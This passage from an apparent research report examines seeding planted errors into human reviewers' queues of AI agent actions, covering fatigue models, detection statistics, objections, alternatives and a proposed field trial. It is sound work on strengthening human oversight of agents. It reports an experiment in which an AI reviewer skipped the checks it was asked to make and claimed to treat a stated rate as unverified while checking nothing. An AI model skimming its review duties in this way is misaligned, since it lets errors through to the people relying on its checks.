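For each seeded error, the record should include its type and difficulty, how many actions the reviewer had already seen, how long the reviewer took, and whether they opened the details. Misses late in a session suggest fatigue, while repeated misses of one type suggest that the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. The record should also include the sound actions that the reviewer rejected.

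Such records could help explain why approval rates change. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, people asked for changes in 11.2 percent of their earliest reviews and 5.6 percent of their latest. If those reviews had included equally difficult seeded errors throughout, and reviewers had caught a steady share of them, the drop would more likely reflect better code than carelessness.

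The employer should decide in advance what happens after a reviewer misses a seeded error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives this advice about canaries that test AI models, and adds that an alarm is a reason to investigate, not proof of misconduct. Both points also apply to people. A single miss may be bad luck, so it should lead to something minor, such as a ten-minute break. Hunter and colleagues would start with a warning and move to a course only if the problem continues.

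Retraining requires more evidence. Suppose a good reviewer catches 80 percent of seeds in the long run and a weak one catches 50 percent. If the employer retrains anyone who catches five or fewer of ten, it will retrain the good reviewer by mistake 3 percent of the time and miss the weak one 38 percent of the time. Waiting for 30 seeds and retraining anyone who catches 19 or fewer keeps the first error at 3 percent and cuts the second to 5 percent. If most of a team scores low enough to trigger retraining, the employer should suspect the workload or the agent before blaming the reviewers.

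### What extra reviews cost a tired reviewer

Every seed uses some of the attention it is meant to protect. *Oversight Has a Capacity* offers a simple formula for this cost:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has seen so far, C is the number they can review before tiring, and r is their reliability, the chance that they catch a dangerous action. Reliability starts at 1, falls by 0.02 for each review beyond capacity, and never drops below 0.2.

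If a reviewer has a capacity of 50 actions and a queue of 50 real ones, their reliability is still 1.0 at the end of the queue. Mixing in 30 seeds puts the last action 30 beyond capacity, where reliability has fallen to 0.4. Average reliability over the whole queue is then 0.88, so the seeds would have to raise detection by about 13 percent to make up for the fatigue they cause.

But 30 seeds among 50 actions is very heavy seeding. At a 3 percent seeding rate, this reviewer would see one or two seeds, and reliability would end at 0.96 or 0.98. Someone who reviewed 1,000 actions alone would reach the floor of 0.2 at the ninetieth action and stay there, with or without seeds. The formula therefore gives a reason to avoid heavy seeding and enormous queues, but little reason to avoid light seeding of a manageable queue.

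Turan used the formula to simulate how many of the 125 actions an AI system should send to a person. The system ranks the actions by risk and approves the safest ones itself.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
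| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a simulation. Turan chose the shape of the decline and the values of 0.02 and 0.2 without fitting them to human data, and the finding that reviewing everything is worse follows largely from those choices. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh and never recovers after a rest. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than a real reviewer would see. The formula also leaves out any benefit from seeded errors, so it can estimate the harm they do but not whether the benefit outweighs it.

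### Objections

Seeds can only imitate known failures, so they may not help reviewers catch new kinds. This worry is justified, because students who searched for planted letters in the laboratory did not get better at finding a letter that was never planted. Drawing seeds from recent audits and regularly adding new types would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Deterrence and relief from monotony might still help with unfamiliar faults, since both make people read more of the material, but nobody has shown this for reviewers of agents.

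Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds by their style. An employer can test for this by mixing seeds with real faults and asking experienced reviewers, or an AI model, to tell them apart. If they do better than chance, the seeds need rewriting.

A harder problem is that reviewers may pass the job to another AI system. Hunter and colleagues expect some users to get through the drills with unmonitored AI tools, and recommend explaining afterwards why such tools may be unreliable or insecure. That explanation is unlikely to persuade someone who still has 500 actions to review. It would be safer for the employer to openly run an approved AI check with full access to the agent's records, and ask reviewers to look for what it misses.

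The AI reviewer may not be diligent either. In Lijo's experiment, 30 percent of the drafts contained an error. When the prompt gave the true rate, the AI reviewer always checked and no errors got through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3 percent, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so the errors got through because it didn't look up those lines. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. These results describe one AI model whose prompt spelled out the costs of checking, so they don't show how people would behave.

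Seeding will probably make people reject more sound actions. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), 234 people judged whether online reviews were genuine with help from an AI system. When an exercise showed them the system's weaknesses early on, they underestimated it and relied on it less. An employer can limit unnecessary rejections by making clear that the agent did not make the planted mistakes and by tracking false rejections alongside catches. The seeding rate is too high if the additional false rejections do more harm than the additional catches of real faults prevent.

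Seeded errors may also reduce trust in the employer. Hunter and colleagues warn that people could become anxious if they expect a trick at any moment, and advise monitoring morale. Announcing the scheme should help, and the breast-screening experiments suggest that it can still work when people know about it.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that seeded errors are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. One safeguard is to show each reviewer's scores only to that reviewer and a trainer, give managers team totals, and delete the details after a few months. However, reviewers who know their manager will never see their scores have less to fear from skimming.

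Rewarding reviewers for their scores could also make the scores less reliable, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A reviewer who earned a bonus for catching seeded errors would do best to study the seeds and reject anything doubtful. The employer should therefore not tie bonuses to the scores, and should judge the scheme by regularly auditing real actions.

### Alternatives

An employer could instead ask people to review less. Users who turn off approval prompts don't always stop supervising. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

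An employer needs evidence to decide which prompts to drop. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of one type of action are faulty, it needs about 300 carefully checked examples with no faults. For 0.1 percent, it needs about 3,000. Lijo uses this calculation to decide when an AI system's work no longer needs checking. An employer could apply it separately to reading files, installing software and deleting data.

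Automated checking can raise the fault rate among the actions a person reviews without planting any errors. Suppose software approves 900 of the 1,000 daily actions and sends the other 100 to a reviewer, including 15 of the 20 faulty ones. The fault rate the reviewer sees rises from 2 to 15 percent. If their sensitivity stays the same, the formula predicts that they would catch about 8 faults, compared with 6 under seeding, while reviewing 100 actions instead of 1,030.

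This comparison somewhat overstates the software's benefit. Five faulty actions run without anyone seeing them, and those that reach the person may be harder to judge than average. In Yan's experiment, people were no more likely to refuse when software removed harmless prompts. Even so, automated checks have stronger direct evidence than seeding does, since in Anthropic's experiment its classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

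Reviewing a whole plan takes less time than approving each step, and people seem to engage with plans more. But a plan only states what the agent intends to do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Someone still has to compare the result with the plan. Users also can't anticipate everything, and Data & Society warns that spelling out every detail in advance defeats the purpose of delegating the work.

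Forced pauses have some experimental support. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who rated their trust in an AI system above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its advice before they could decide. They relied on the AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. A ten-second pause on each of 1,000 actions would take almost three hours, so pauses make sense only for the riskiest actions. By contrast, the redesigned display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

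Rotation and rest are the most direct remedies for fatigue. At Fort Bliss, ten-minute rests improved detection, while extra lights and tones did not. If people could review only 50 actions before tiring, reviewing 1,000 a day would require 20 reviewers, or fewer if breaks restored them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between work with AI and the same work without it, which would help them keep the skills to recognise a fault.

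These measures can work alongside seeding, but they change how much of it is needed. At 100 prompts a day, a 3 percent rate gives three seeds, too few to learn much about a team within a week. A 10 percent rate gives ten and takes only five minutes. An employer would do best to shorten the queue first, then seed what remains.

### A trial on unseeded errors

Dhanorkar and colleagues note that controlled research on human oversight mostly uses artificial checking tasks. To find out whether seeding helps at work, an employer, or several together, would have to compare how many real faults people catch with and without it. The trial could randomly assign 150 reviewers to three equal groups for three months:

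- One group reviews the agent's work as usual and spends a few extra minutes a day resting.
- Another reviews the same number of extra actions as the seeded group, but all of them are sound.
- The last sees seeds in 3 percent of its reviews, with immediate feedback.

The resting group makes the comparison fair because seeding has to be better than other uses of the same time. The group with extra sound actions shows how much harm the added workload does by itself.

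Auditors would then examine a random sample of real actions from every group, without knowing the reviewer's group or decision. The main result would be the share of real faults that each group caught. The auditors would also count wrongly rejected actions, to show whether any gain came from better judgement or just from greater suspicion. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies track a similar figure, the share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects at each level of oversight.

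The trial would have to be large. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40 to 50 percent requires about 390 real faults in each group. Results for faults reviewed by the same person are correlated because some people are better at the job than others. If that correlation is 0.05 and each reviewer contributes 12 faults, the requirement rises to about 600 per group, or 50 reviewers. When 1 percent of actions are faulty, auditors must examine 1,200 actions per reviewer to find those 12 faults, or 180,000 in all. AI tools could do much of the initial screening, as long as they treat every group alike and experts also check a random sample of the actions the tools clear.

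If only 0.1 percent of actions are faulty, the audit becomes ten times larger and probably unaffordable. The researchers could then plant a separate set of test faults in all three groups, using types that never appear among the seeds, and keep them secret until the trial ended. Twelve test faults among 6,000 actions would be too few to change what people expect. They would be a weaker test than real faults because they are planted, but they would show whether practice with some types of fault helps people find other types.

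Colleagues in different groups may warn each other about seeds, so assigning whole teams at random would be better, although this requires more people. The researchers should also record whether reviewers use other AI tools, since the seeds could lead them to do so. In a fourth month, the seeds would stop while the audits continued, to show whether reviewers had learned to recognise new kinds of fault or had only come to expect more faults.
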